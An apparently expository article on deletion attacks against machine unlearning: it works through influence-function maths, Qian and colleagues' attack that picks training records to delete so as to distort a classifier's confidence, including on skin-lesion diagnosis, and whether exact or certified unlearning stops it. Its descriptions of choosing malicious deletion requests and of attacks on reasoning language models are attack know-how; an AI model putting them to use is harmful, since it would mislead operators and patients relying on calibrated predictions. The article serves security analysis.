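Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found this pattern in published economics research. They estimated each record's effect on a result and dropped the records that changed the result most in one direction. Removing less than 1% of the sample overturned several findings, including some with small standard errors. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. This sensitivity can occur even when the data contain no gross outliers and the statistical model is correct. Other findings held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

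Sorting also makes the search practical. Testing every way of dropping 4 records from 400 would require over a billion analyses, which would take more than 33 years at one second each. The approximation by Broderick and colleagues needs one analysis, a quick calculation for each record, and a sort.

### The retraining change and the approximation gap

The formula for one deletion estimates only the retraining change. Approximate unlearning can add an approximation gap. For any input, let *c* be the model's confidence in its original label, with subscripts for the original, retrained and unlearned models:

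$$c_{\text{unlearned}}-c_{\text{original}}=\underbrace{(c_{\text{retrained}}-c_{\text{original}})}_{\text{retraining change}}+\underbrace{(c_{\text{unlearned}}-c_{\text{retrained}})}_{\text{approximation gap}}$$

The two parts can have the same sign, as in the opening example, or opposite signs. The size of the overall shift alone therefore doesn't show whether an unlearning method is accurate.

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) studied the approximation gap input by input. They examined ordinary deletions, not attacks, and found that several common methods do the most damage to inputs that resemble the forget set.

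One such method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the deleted record. Each step changes the weights so that the model fits that record worse. Dolgova and Stich analysed it in linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a label. After *T* steps, the unlearned model's expected squared error on a retained record exceeds the retrained model's by

$$(x_q^{\top}x_f)^2\cdot C\cdot s^2+\text{a remainder that shrinks as }1/n$$

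Here *s*² is the variance of the random noise in the data. *C* depends on the deleted record, the step size and the number of steps, but not on the query. If one retained record overlaps with the deleted record twice as much as another does, its excess error is four times as large.

The model's error on the deleted record grows by a constant factor at each step, so *C* grows quickly. With a factor of 1.1, going from 10 steps to 20 makes *C* about 13 times larger. The proof also shows that retraining after one deletion changes the expected squared error by only about 1/*n*², so in a large training set, almost all the damage from gradient ascent is approximation gap. Gradient ascent uses only the deleted record and ignores how the other records constrain the model.

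Another method, random labelling, continues training on the deleted records but gives them random labels. Dolgova and Stich analysed it in logistic regression with at least as many features as records, so that the model can fit every training record's logit exactly. In their setup, retraining leaves the logits of the retained records unchanged, and any shift is pure approximation gap. They derived the shift exactly. Leaving aside weight decay, which gradually shrinks all the weights, a retained record's logit moves by

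$$\alpha_q^{\top}\,\Delta m_F$$

The first factor contains the coefficients of the query's projection onto the deleted records, which is the closest approximation to the query that can be made by adding multiples of those records. The second lists the changes in the deleted records' logits. Suppose the query is a retained record, there is one deleted record, and the coefficient is 0.5. If random labelling lowers the deleted record's logit from 4 to 1, the retained record's logit falls by 1.5. A retained record that started at 3.0 would keep its label, but its confidence would drop from 95.3% to 81.8%.

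If training on random labels continues long enough with weight decay, the average logit for every input goes to zero, which means a confidence of 50%. Stopping early limits the damage, but the training still moves confidence toward 50%.

Operators often try to repair such damage by fine-tuning, or training the model further on the retained data with the correct labels. Dolgova and Stich proved that fine-tuning on all the retained data can bring the average logits of the retained records back to those of the retrained model, in the limit where weight decay becomes negligible. The logits for new inputs can still be wrong. If we write a new input as a combination of retained and deleted records, the unlearned model omits the part of the logit that the retrained model would give to the deleted component. An operator who compares the two models only on retained data could therefore find perfect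 agreement even though the unlearned model gives the wrong confidence for new patients.

### What happened with images

Dolgova and Stich then tested these methods on ResNet-56, an image network, using the CIFAR-100 collection. They deleted half of the training images of couches and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

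| Method | All test images | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labelling | 67.9 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 67.6 | 95.2 | 58.6 |

Influence unlearning, which updates the weights using a version of the formula above, came within 0.6 points of retraining on the whole test set. But it was 17.6 points worse on test couches and 25 points worse on retained couches. The gap on test couches barely affects the overall figure because couches are only one of a hundred classes. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, recognised more test couches than the retrained model did. It also recognised 79.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model, so it had not forgotten enough.

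The gap widened when they deleted 90% of the training couches. Influence unlearning then recognised only 17.6% of the retained couches, compared with 98.8% for retraining, while its accuracy on all retained images was still 97.8%. The retrained model recognised only 17.8% of the test couches, down from 49.6% after the smaller deletion, so deleting many similar records can do a lot of harm even when unlearning is exact.

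Dolgova and Stich also measured the probability that each model gave to the correct label, and sorted the images by similarity to the forget set. The differences from retraining were largest for the most similar images, among both retained and test images. They found the same pattern with five other classes, and with a different type of network on photographs of house numbers. They propose a repair, Local Teacher Distillation, which replaces random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on similar retained records.

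These experiments support the idea that unlearning errors concentrate near the deleted data, but they don't show that anyone can control those errors. The forget sets were large parts of a single class, and nobody chose the records to hit a particular target. Many labels also changed. An attacker who wants to change only the confidence has to do much less damage.

### Where the linear estimate fails

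**Large forget sets.** Adding up separate effects assumes that the curvature stays the same, but deleting records removes curvature as well. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for linear regression with one feature. In the notation used here, with *S* for the set of deleted records and *p* for the predicted value, deleting *S* changes the weight by

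$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the separate effects. The denominator contains only the remaining records, so each deletion shrinks it and makes the total larger. This gives a rough correction to the worked example, where twenty deletions lowered the logit by an estimated 2.6. If the deleted records supplied 10% of the relevant curvature, the real drop would be 2.6/0.9, or 2.89, leaving a logit of 0.11 and a confidence of 52.8%. If they supplied 15%, the drop would be 3.06 and the label would have flipped.

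In the 10% case, an operator who unlearned by applying the uncorrected estimate would get 59.9% confidence. The retraining change would be a fall of 42.5 points and the approximation gap would be a rise of 7.1 points, so the approximation would hide part of the harm that exact retraining would do.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested the estimate on logistic regression. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training records, then deleted each group and retrained the model. The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. But they usually understated the change in the model's prediction, sometimes by a lot, so an attacker relying on them could flip a label by mistake. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases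 where this pattern fails, so an attacker can't assume the estimate is always too low. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), Basu, You and Feizi added a correction for larger changes, which improved the estimates for linear models.

Deleting several records together can also have a large effect when none of them matters much alone. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this with five data points. Deleting the three leftmost points flattens the fitted line completely, but another point has the largest effect on its own. A search that starts by deleting that point can't reach the best set of three. For the same reason, an operator who scores each requested deletion separately could miss a harmful combination.

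The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, but neither holds for most deep networks. Koh and Liang found that estimates for single records could still be useful for a small image network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports preliminary tests on groups of records, where the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks and poor for large ones. Because Qian and colleagues attacked deep image classifiers, the formula can explain why their attack is possible but cannot reliably predict how much it changes the model's confidence.

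Unlearning methods based on these estimates can also fail badly enough for any accuracy test to detect. Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 25 handwritten digits with the worst logits from a small network's training data. A retrained model was 98.72% accurate, but in a representative run influence unlearning left accuracy at 11.71%. When a random 5% of CIFAR-10 was deleted, accuracy after influence unlearning ranged from 16% to 88%, depending on the settings.

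Retraining is random, so the retraining change varies from run to run. In the couch experiment, the retrained models' accuracy on test couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs. Confidence on a single input can vary too, and someone who compares against only one retrained model may mistake that variation for an approximation gap. In the opening example, the first patient's gap was 11 points, but it could be anything from 6 to 16 points if other retrainings gave that patient a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80.

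## What did the first study of this attack do and find?

Qian and colleagues found that deleting chosen records could more than triple a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE). On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.100 before any deletions, 0.100 after random deletions and 0.338 after the chosen ones. They presented this work at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, in 2025. They tested the attack on several image datasets, with several ways of estimating confidence and six unlearning methods. The six-page paper omits some of the numbers needed to judge how practical the attack is.

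### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker poses as one or more ordinary users and asks the operator to erase genuine training records. The attacker never alters the target inputs, the labels or the model's weights.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model and its training data, and can calculate a deletion's effect before requesting it. Few real attackers know that much, so white-box results show how much damage is possible rather than how much to expect. In the black-box setting, the attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, finds the deletions that would damage it most, and requests them from the real operator. This attacker still has to know some of the operator's training records, because the requests have to match stored records.

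The attacker wants the model to be either less sure or more sure of its predictions on the target inputs, with the labels unchanged.

### How the attack chooses records

To choose which records to delete, the attacker has to score candidate sets by what the model would look like after unlearning them. There are far too many sets to try each one, so Qian and colleagues use closed-form updates, which are formulas that estimate the unlearned weights in a single step.

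The simplest, the first-order update, is a single step of gradient ascent on the deleted record. For the two-label logistic regression described earlier, with τ for the length of the step, deleting one record changes a query's logit by

$$\Delta m_q = \tau\,(p_f-y_f)\,x_q^{\top}x_f$$

This is the earlier formula for one deletion, without the Hessian, so the effect depends only on the model's error on the deleted record and the plain similarity between that record and the query. Distant records therefore have little effect under a first-order update, which helps explain why Qian and colleagues draw their candidate deletions from the target inputs' nearest neighbours in the training data.

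The shortcut makes the search faster, but it could miss useful records, because the effect of deleting a record when an operator retrains depends on similarity after the Hessian's adjustment. An attacker with more computing power might therefore do more damage than these experiments show. As with AdvUA, though, the neighbours of one patient's photograph would usually belong to many different people.

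To lower confidence, the attack looks for deletions that shrink the margin on the target inputs without pushing it past zero. In simplified form, it minimises the sum of the positive margins over all targets *t*:

$$\sum_t \max(m_t,\,0)$$

Shrinking a target's margin reduces the sum only until the margin reaches zero, so pushing the target deep into another class gains nothing. This favours keeping the label. Another term is meant to make the target inputs look natural alongside the rest of the data.

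The sum doesn't penalise a flip either, so labels can still change. Suppose an attacker targets two moles that the model labels benign, with logits of 3.0 and 1.2, and that each deletion lowers both logits by 0.13.

| Deletions | Logit of mole A | Logit of mole B | Sum of positive margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| 9 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.70 | −0.10 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 0.40 | −1.40 | 0.40 |

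The tenth deletion flips the prediction for mole B to malignant, but the sum keeps falling because mole A's margin can still shrink. After twenty deletions, the attack has lowered the sum as intended, but the model now classifies mole B as malignant with 80% confidence. With two labels, the new prediction has a positive margin, but the sum uses the margin in favour of the original label, which is now negative. Such flips become more likely as the number of targets grows and as their starting margins differ more. Experiments are needed to determine how many predicted labels stay the same.

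### The effect on calibration

The main results use softmax confidence, the ordinary output of a classifier. ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The last column is the ECE after the attack minus the ECE after random deletion.

| Image collection | ECE before | After random deletion | After the attack | Excess over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 | 0.238 |
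| CIFAR-100 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.353 | 0.162 |

Any deletion can disturb a model, so the random deletions show how much of the rise in ECE comes from unlearning in general rather than from the choice of records. On the two CIFAR collections, random deletion barely changed the ECE. On ImageNet-100, it raised the ECE by 0.052, about a quarter of the total rise under attack, so some of the damage there came from unlearning in general, but most came from the choice of records.

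The ECE ignores the direction of an error, so the table alone doesn't show whether the models became overconfident or underconfident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone can produce an ECE of 0.338 only if the model gets at most 66.2% of the inputs right. Good CIFAR-10 classifiers do much better than that on ordinary test images. Unless Qian and colleagues measured the ECE on unusually hard inputs, many of the predictions behind that figure must have become underconfident.

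The models were also poorly calibrated before the attack. The CIFAR-100 model that Qian and colleagues attacked already had an average gap of about 20 points between its confidence and its accuracy. For comparison, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a CIFAR-100 network with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%, a gap of 15 points. A careful operator would correct such a model's confidence before relying on it.

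Qian and colleagues therefore also attacked models with better confidence estimates. They report that on CIFAR-10 the attack works against deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. This makes the finding more relevant to operators who already take some care over calibration, although unlearning changes the model, so an earlier correction may no longer fit it.

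### Larger label sets for skin lesions

The test most similar to clinical use was on ISIC 2018, where the attack aimed to make conformal prediction return more possible diagnoses for the target images.

One common way to build a conformal set is to add labels, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes a cut-off that the operator calculates from held-out cases. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9 and the model gives the most likely of seven diagnoses a probability of 0.92. The set then contains only that diagnosis. If deletions lower its probability to 0.40, and the next four diagnoses get 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.06, the total doesn't pass 0.9 until the fifth is added. The clinician now sees five possible diagnoses instead of one, although the most likely diagnosis hasn't changed.

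Qian and colleagues report that the attack succeeded here as well. This is consistent with the coverage guarantee, which holds on average over cases drawn from the same source as the held-back ones. It doesn't ensure that the sets are small or that they are reliable for inputs an attacker has chosen.

### Comparison with attacks on labels

Qian and colleagues compared the attack with older deletion attacks designed to change a model's predicted labels, including the one in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023), by some of the same researchers. That paper considers one attacker who submits all the harmful requests at once and another who submits them over time, planning each request around the effects of earlier ones.

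The comparison used first-order unlearning and included only inputs whose labels had stayed the same. On those inputs, the new attack distorted confidence much more. This is reasonable because an attack that tries to flip labels isn't designed to stop just short of the boundary. But the comparison also favours the new attack. It excludes the inputs on which a label-changing attack succeeds, leaving those the attack moved least, many of which probably started far from the boundary. The result therefore shows that the new attack is better at moving confidence while keeping labels, which is what it was built for, but not that it does more harm overall.

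### Two defences that did not stop it

Qian and colleagues tried two existing defences, adversarial training and adversarial poisoning, and the attack remained effective against both. In adversarial poisoning, the developer generates harmful training examples during training so that the model learns to resist them.

Neither defence was designed for this attack. Adversarial training protects against altered inputs and adversarial poisoning against corrupted training records, but this attack leaves the inputs unchanged and involves only genuine records. The two failures are weak evidence that the attack is hard to defend against in general, but they do show that an operator who already uses robust training shouldn't assume it covers deletion requests.

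### Transfer to other models and unlearning methods

In the black-box experiments, Qian and colleagues used a surrogate model to choose the deletions, then applied them to a CIFAR-10 model with a different architecture. The deletions still raised the ECE. Attacks that depend on the exact weights of one network tend to fail on another, so this result suggests that the chosen records matter because of where they lie in the data. If a photograph is one of the few training images that resemble the target, most networks will rely on it to some extent.

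They also tested whether the attacker needs to know how the operator unlearns. They chose the deletions with first-order unlearning in mind, and then used five other methods to carry them out:

- SISA retrains the models whose shards held the deleted records.
- Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more for the deleted records than for the rest of the data.
- Unrolling SGD estimates how much the deleted records contributed during training, and takes that contribution back out of the weights.
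- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, with less noise where the retained data depend on them.
- Second-order unlearning uses the curvature of the loss, as in the earlier formula with the Hessian.

The attack transferred to all five unlearning methods. They work so differently that a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. SISA provides the strongest evidence because it unlearns data exactly, so approximation error can't explain any damage there.

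The transfer tests don't separate the damage caused by removing the records from the damage caused by only approximating retraining. Separating them would require, for each method, the confidence of the original, retrained and unlearned models on the same target inputs. Without the retrained model's figures, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.100 to 0.338 would also have followed from full retraining. The first-order update ignores how the retained records constrain the weights, so its approximation gap could be large, particularly near the deleted records.

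### What the theorem explains

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem (Theorem 1) that logistic regression tends to be overconfident, and more so when there are fewer training records per feature. Deletion removes records, so it should make overconfidence worse.

Bai and colleagues had proved almost the same statement in 2021, without any unlearning. Most people blamed overconfidence on networks so large that they could memorise their training data. Bai and colleagues showed that it also arises in a small model that suits its data perfectly. They defined the calibration error at a stated probability *p* as

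$$\Delta_p = p-\Pr(Y=1 \mid \text{the model states } p)$$

A positive value for *p* above one half means overconfidence. With *n* training records and *d* features, they proved that when both are large and *n* is much larger than *d*,

$$\Delta_p \approx C_p\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where *C* is positive and depends on *p*. Their explanation starts from the fitted weights, which differ from the true ones because the sample is finite. The weights point in a slightly wrong direction, and part of every score therefore reflects noise in the sample. When the model gives an input an extreme score, the true score is usually less extreme, and the stated probability is too high. More records reduce the noise.

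The proof assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, that a logistic model generated the labels, and that training doesn't penalise large weights. The result also depends on the number of features growing along with the number of records. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of records grows, then under classical theory the error is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different kind of classifier that is underconfident at some probabilities, so classifiers trained on data aren't always overconfident.

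The theorem explains little of the attack, because the error it predicts depends on how many records the operator deletes, not which ones. One of Bai and colleagues' simulations used 2,000 records and 100 features, a ratio of 0.05. Deleting 5% of the records would raise the ratio to about 0.053. If the model had been overconfident by 4 points, that would increase to about 4.2. An attacker relying on this effect alone would have to delete about 70% of the training data to make the error 3.4 times as large, as happened to the ECE on CIFAR-10.

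The theorem also predicts the same result for chosen deletions as for random ones, but the experiments found a large difference between them. It can't account for underconfidence. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply after an attack, because it assumes that the training records are a random sample, and they no longer are once someone has deleted selected ones. The earlier calculation of how the records' effects on a logit add up is a better guide to why the attack works.

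### The missing numbers

The paper doesn't state how many records the attacker had to delete for each result, which inputs were used to compute the ECE, or what share of the target inputs kept their labels. It presents several results only in figures and defers its proofs. *Publications*, co-author Zhao's web page listing the group's work, places the paper on pages 5130 to 5135 of the proceedings but doesn't link to code or a longer version. Neither appears to be public elsewhere.

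The number of deletions determines whether the attack is practical. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An attacker who needs to delete 50 of them might manage with a few accomplices, but one who needs to delete 2,500 would have to control 5% of the training data. A burst of that many requests would also be easier to notice.

The meaning of the 0.338 depends on which inputs Qian and colleagues used to measure the ECE. If they used 10,000 test images, of which 100 were targets, changing the confidence of the targets alone could change the ECE by at most 0.02, because each changed prediction affects at most two bins. To raise the ECE by 0.238 over the whole test set, deletions would have to change the confidence of at least 12% of all predictions. A routine calibration check could detect such widespread damage. If they measured the ECE on the targets alone, the damage could be confined to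 a small group, and the same check might miss it.

A small group can also show a calibration error by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions in a bin at 80% confidence, eight will be right on average, but in any one test it may be seven or nine. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy from chance alone is 9.7 points. An ECE of 0.100 before the attack could therefore reflect a small sample as much as a badly calibrated model. Chance affects the figures both before and after the attack, so it is a poor explanation for a rise to 0.338, but it makes the exact figures less certain.

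The share of targeted inputs that keep their predicted labels matters most for the paper's central claim. The loss favours keeping labels but doesn't guarantee it, and an attack that flips a fifth of its targets would be far easier to catch than one that flips none. The paper compares the attack with older ones only on inputs whose labels didn't change. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but an operator can't tell from it how many labels changed.

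### Related findings since 2025

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest evidence comes from the same researchers. Zhao lists a 2024 study, *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining in the Context of the Right to Be Forgotten*, in which chosen deletions made models less fair while their accuracy held up. This supports the general idea that deletions can cause damage an accuracy test doesn't measure, but the study doesn't address confidence. The group's 2026 benchmark for attacks on language-model unlearning, LUSB, is broader, covering 13 model architectures and 9 unlearning methods, but its main findings concern harmful instructions that a model should refuse and hidden triggers planted in training data.

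Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, came closer to the idea of leaving a model's answer unchanged while damaging something else. They attacked reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2025 paper, which the new paper doesn't cite.

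The study's main attack changes the final answer and makes the written reasoning support the wrong one. A variation aims to make the reasoning worse while keeping the answer the same. The study tested this variation on a model with 1.5 billion weights by requesting the removal of between 2% and 10% of the training examples from a safety dataset called Star-1. With one unlearning method, the reasoning score fell by about 40% when the requests covered 2% of the examples and by about 70% when they covered 10%. The score for final answers stayed at or above its original level.

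Both scores measure how much of a reference text reappears, in the same order, in the model's output, not whether the argument is valid. A model that reached the same conclusion through different but valid reasoning would lose points, so a 70% fall doesn't mean 70% of the reasoning is wrong.

Unlike the 2025 paper, this one reports how much data the attacker deletes, and the shares are large. An attacker who controlled 10% of a company's training data would already have a great deal of influence. Chen and colleagues found that deleting unaltered records did less damage than deleting records to which the attacker had added a short string of text. They attribute this to the attacker having fewer choices when the records are unaltered.

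The paper calls the attack with unaltered records an "exact unlearning attack", but all four unlearning methods in the experiments are approximate, so the results don't show what retraining would do. The black-box test is also weaker than it sounds, because the attacker chose the examples from a collection of tweets and the operator then unlearned them from a model trained on film reviews. An operator who checked the training data for these examples would find no match.

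Chen and colleagues say their method could also be used to attack a reasoning model's uncertainty while preserving its general performance, but they did not test this.

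## Do exact and certified unlearning prevent the attack?

Neither exact nor certified unlearning prevents the attack. Both are designed to match the model that retraining without the deleted records would produce, and if the attacker chose those records well, the retrained model also has the wrong confidence. These methods can only limit the approximation gap, which is the error that an update using less compute than full retraining adds to the change retraining itself would cause.

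### How SISA deletes a record

SISA, the exact method that Qian and colleagues tested, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The operator trains a separate model on each shard of the data and combines the models' outputs. In *Machine Unlearning*, the operator also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each new slice.

To delete a record, the operator goes back to the weights saved just before that record's slice and repeats the training from there without the record. Because neither the saved weights nor the other shards' models depended on the record, the result has the same distribution as retraining the whole system without it. The experiments on simple tasks used 20 shards with 50 slices each. Deleting a record from the last slice of a shard takes very little retraining, but deleting one from the first slice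 means retraining that shard's model completely, on about a twentieth of the data.

Sharding saved time only with fewer than about three deletion requests per shard. Smaller shards also produce less accurate models. Accuracy fell by less than two points on simple tasks, but by 19.45 points on ImageNet, where a prediction counted as right if the true label was among the model's top five. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

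The meaning of confidence depends on how the operator combines the models' outputs. In a majority vote, each model contributes only its label, so with five models the share of votes can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The operator can instead average the models' probabilities. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that averaging made little difference to accuracy on simple data but improved it on ImageNet.

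Sharding does little to weaken the attack. Each deletion affects only one model in twenty, but that model has only a twentieth of the data, so each record has about twenty times as much influence on it. The two factors roughly cancel when the operator averages the outputs. If the shards contain similar data, the twenty deletions that lowered a mole's logit by 2.6 in the earlier example would lower the average logit by about the same amount.

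The attack is limited if all the chosen records happen to be in one shard, because only one of the twenty models then changes and the average of their probabilities can't fall by more than 5 points. But if the operator assigns records to shards at random, the attacker's records will usually be spread across many of them.

### What a certificate guarantees

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined certified removal by comparing two probabilities. Let *T* be any set of possible models, for example all those that give a particular mole a confidence below 0.7. Let *P*<sub>U</sub>(*T*) be the probability that unlearning produces a model in this set, and *P*<sub>R</sub>(*T*) the probability that retraining does. An unlearning method is certified if, for every set *T*, every training set and every deleted record,

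$$P_U(T) \le e^{\epsilon} P_R(T) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_R(T) \le e^{\epsilon} P_U(T) + \delta$$

Both inequalities are necessary. Without the one on the right, the definition would allow unlearning to almost never produce some models that retraining often produces, and an observer could use their absence to tell the two apart. Full retraining satisfies the definition with epsilon and delta both zero. Guo and colleagues stated the definition for one record, but an operator can apply it to a batch if the proof covers the whole batch.

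The original model doesn't appear in either inequality. A certificate therefore limits how far the unlearned model can be from the retrained model, but not how far the retrained model can be from the original.

Suppose an attacker has chosen records whose deletion would make retraining put the mole's confidence below 0.7 with probability 0.9. The operator uses a certified method with an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.01. Rearranging the inequality on the right gives

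$$P_U(T) \ge \frac{0.9-0.01}{e^{0.5}} \approx 0.54$$

The certificate guarantees that the attack succeeds more than half the time. Applying the inequality on the left to the models that keep the confidence at 0.7 or above gives a stronger result. Retraining produces such a model with probability 0.1, so unlearning produces one with probability at most 1.65 × 0.1 + 0.01, or about 0.175. The attack therefore succeeds at least 82% of the time. A stricter certificate brings this lower bound closer to 90% because it makes the unlearned model more like the retrained one.

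The certificate does help when the damage would come from a careless approximation. If retraining would put the mole below the threshold with probability 0.01, the same certified method can do so with probability at most 1.65 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 0.026. A large epsilon removes this protection. At an epsilon of 5, the bound is 1.49, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

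### How an operator earns the certificate

Guo and colleagues proved such a guarantee for linear models, including logistic regression. Their update is the influence formula from earlier, with the curvature calculated from the remaining records. It gives exactly the retrained weights for least-squares regression but leaves a small error for logistic regression. Even a tiny error can reveal that a record was once in the data. In their example, each record has a feature that no other record has, so the model gives that feature a nonzero weight only if it was trained on that record. If the update leaves even a small part of that weight, it shows that the record was in the data.

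Certified unlearning methods hide the error with noise. During training, the operator adds a random linear term to the loss, which moves the final weights by a random amount. If this movement is large enough compared with the error, an observer can't tell whether the operator updated the model or retrained it. The upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the operator keeps a running total and has to retrain when it reaches a level set by epsilon, delta and the amount of noise.

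*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes a slow-down attack that exploits this running total. The attacker controls some users, makes small changes to their records before training, and later asks the operator to delete those records. The attacker chooses the changes so that each deletion adds as much as possible to the total. The aim is to waste the operator's computing time by forcing retraining, which took about a thousand times as long as an approximate update in tests by Guo and colleagues.

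Suppose, for illustration, that an update takes 1 unit of computation and retraining takes 1,000. If the operator can process 10,000 ordinary deletions before retraining once, the total is 11,000 units. If each deleted record has been altered to use up a hundred times as much of the allowance, the same 10,000 deletions require retraining 100 times, and the total rises to 110,000 units.

The slow-down attack lets an attacker decide when a certified system retrains, but it doesn't distort confidence. Retraining is a good response to approximation error, but it doesn't prevent the attack on confidence, because retraining without the records the attacker chose still produces the retraining change.

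Some operators can't retrain because they no longer have the training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that use only the trained model and the records to be deleted. It shows that different training sets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion.

The median is a simple example. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {0, 2, 3} both have a median of 2. If we delete the 3 from each and take the lower of the two remaining numbers as the median, we get 1 and 0. The old median and the deleted 3 aren't enough to determine which answer is right. Radić and colleagues derived limits on how closely methods that use only the old model and the deleted data can match retraining for several standard learning algorithms. The first-order update that Qian and colleagues used to choose deletions has the same limitation.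 For such methods, an approximation gap may be unavoidable unless the model stores extra information about its training data.

### How many deletions, and who chooses them

Unlike the one-record definition, later definitions addressed how many records an operator can delete before the model becomes much worse and what happens when people choose their requests after seeing the model.

Sekhari and colleagues answered the first question in 2021 with a measure called deletion capacity. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates it as the largest number of records an operator can unlearn while the model's average loss on new cases stays within a chosen distance of the best possible. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap between the known upper and lower bounds for one family of methods.

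Deletion capacity protects average performance, but this attacker targets particular inputs. In the earlier example, twenty deletions lowered the model's confidence that a mole was benign from 95.3% to 59.9%. If the mole is in fact benign, the loss on it rises by about 0.46. Averaged over 10,000 patients, that is an increase of less than 0.00005. An operator could therefore stay well within the deletion capacity while the attack succeeded.

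*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) restates an early definition of unlearning by Ginart and colleagues, which requires people to choose their deletion requests independently of the trained model. A white-box attacker violates this condition by studying the model before choosing the requests. A black-box attacker who works only from a surrogate comes closer to meeting it, because the requests don't depend on the random choices made while training the real model.

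Suppose one of SISA's shard models gives a mole a confidence of only 0.6 because of an unlucky random start, when most training runs would give 0.9. An attacker who notices this can request deletions only from other shards, so that the operator keeps the unlucky model. Full retraining would have replaced it with a new one, which would probably be more confident. Every step of SISA is correct, but the result no longer has the distribution that full retraining would give, because the attacker used the outcome of the first training run to choose which shard models were kept.

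Gupta and colleagues addressed such requests in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). Their definition allows each request to depend on everything the operator has published so far, and still requires the unlearned model to resemble a retrained one. According to Chourasia and Shah, the definition requires only one of the two inequalities and allows a small probability that the sequence of requests breaks the guarantee. This may matter little in practice, since *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) notes that, as far as its authors know, all actual unlearning algorithms satisfy a stronger version with both inequalities.

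An adaptive guarantee would rule out the trick with the unlucky shard. But it still uses retraining as its standard, so an attacker doesn't need the trick if the change caused by retraining itself does enough damage.

Chourasia and Shah argue that retraining is the wrong standard even for privacy. In their example, an operator publishes the sum of some numbers. The data are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, so the sum is −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The operator then recalculates the sum exactly and publishes 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who sees only the new sum, but knows how people react to the first one, can tell whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

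They propose instead that the published model be hard to tell apart from something that doesn't depend on the deleted record, whether or not the model resembles a retrained one. The operator must also keep no hidden calculations that depend on deleted records. To cover requests that depend on earlier outputs, they add differential privacy, which limits how much any remaining record can influence the model. This limit also restricts the attack on confidence, as the last part of this section explains.

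### Experiments with exact unlearning

By this argument, the attack should work even when unlearning is exact, and Qian and colleagues found that it did transfer to SISA. They hadn't tailored the deletions to SISA, so an attacker who did could probably do more damage.

But SISA differs from retraining one model on all the remaining data, and its smaller models may be easier to disturb. Qian and colleagues didn't test ordinary full retraining. Jasiorski and colleagues compared the two after random deletions, using a SISA system with three shards of five slices each. Before deletions, SISA's accuracy was less than 0.7 points below that of ordinary training on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of animal faces. As deletions increased from 5% to 30% of the records, full retraining lost almost no accuracy, but SISA's accuracy declined steadily.

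Full retraining also lost little accuracy in their test with the 25 worst digits, dropping only from 99.02% to 98.72%. They conclude that exact unlearning is very resistant to an attacker who knows nothing about the training data, but that its resistance to stronger attackers is hard to assess.

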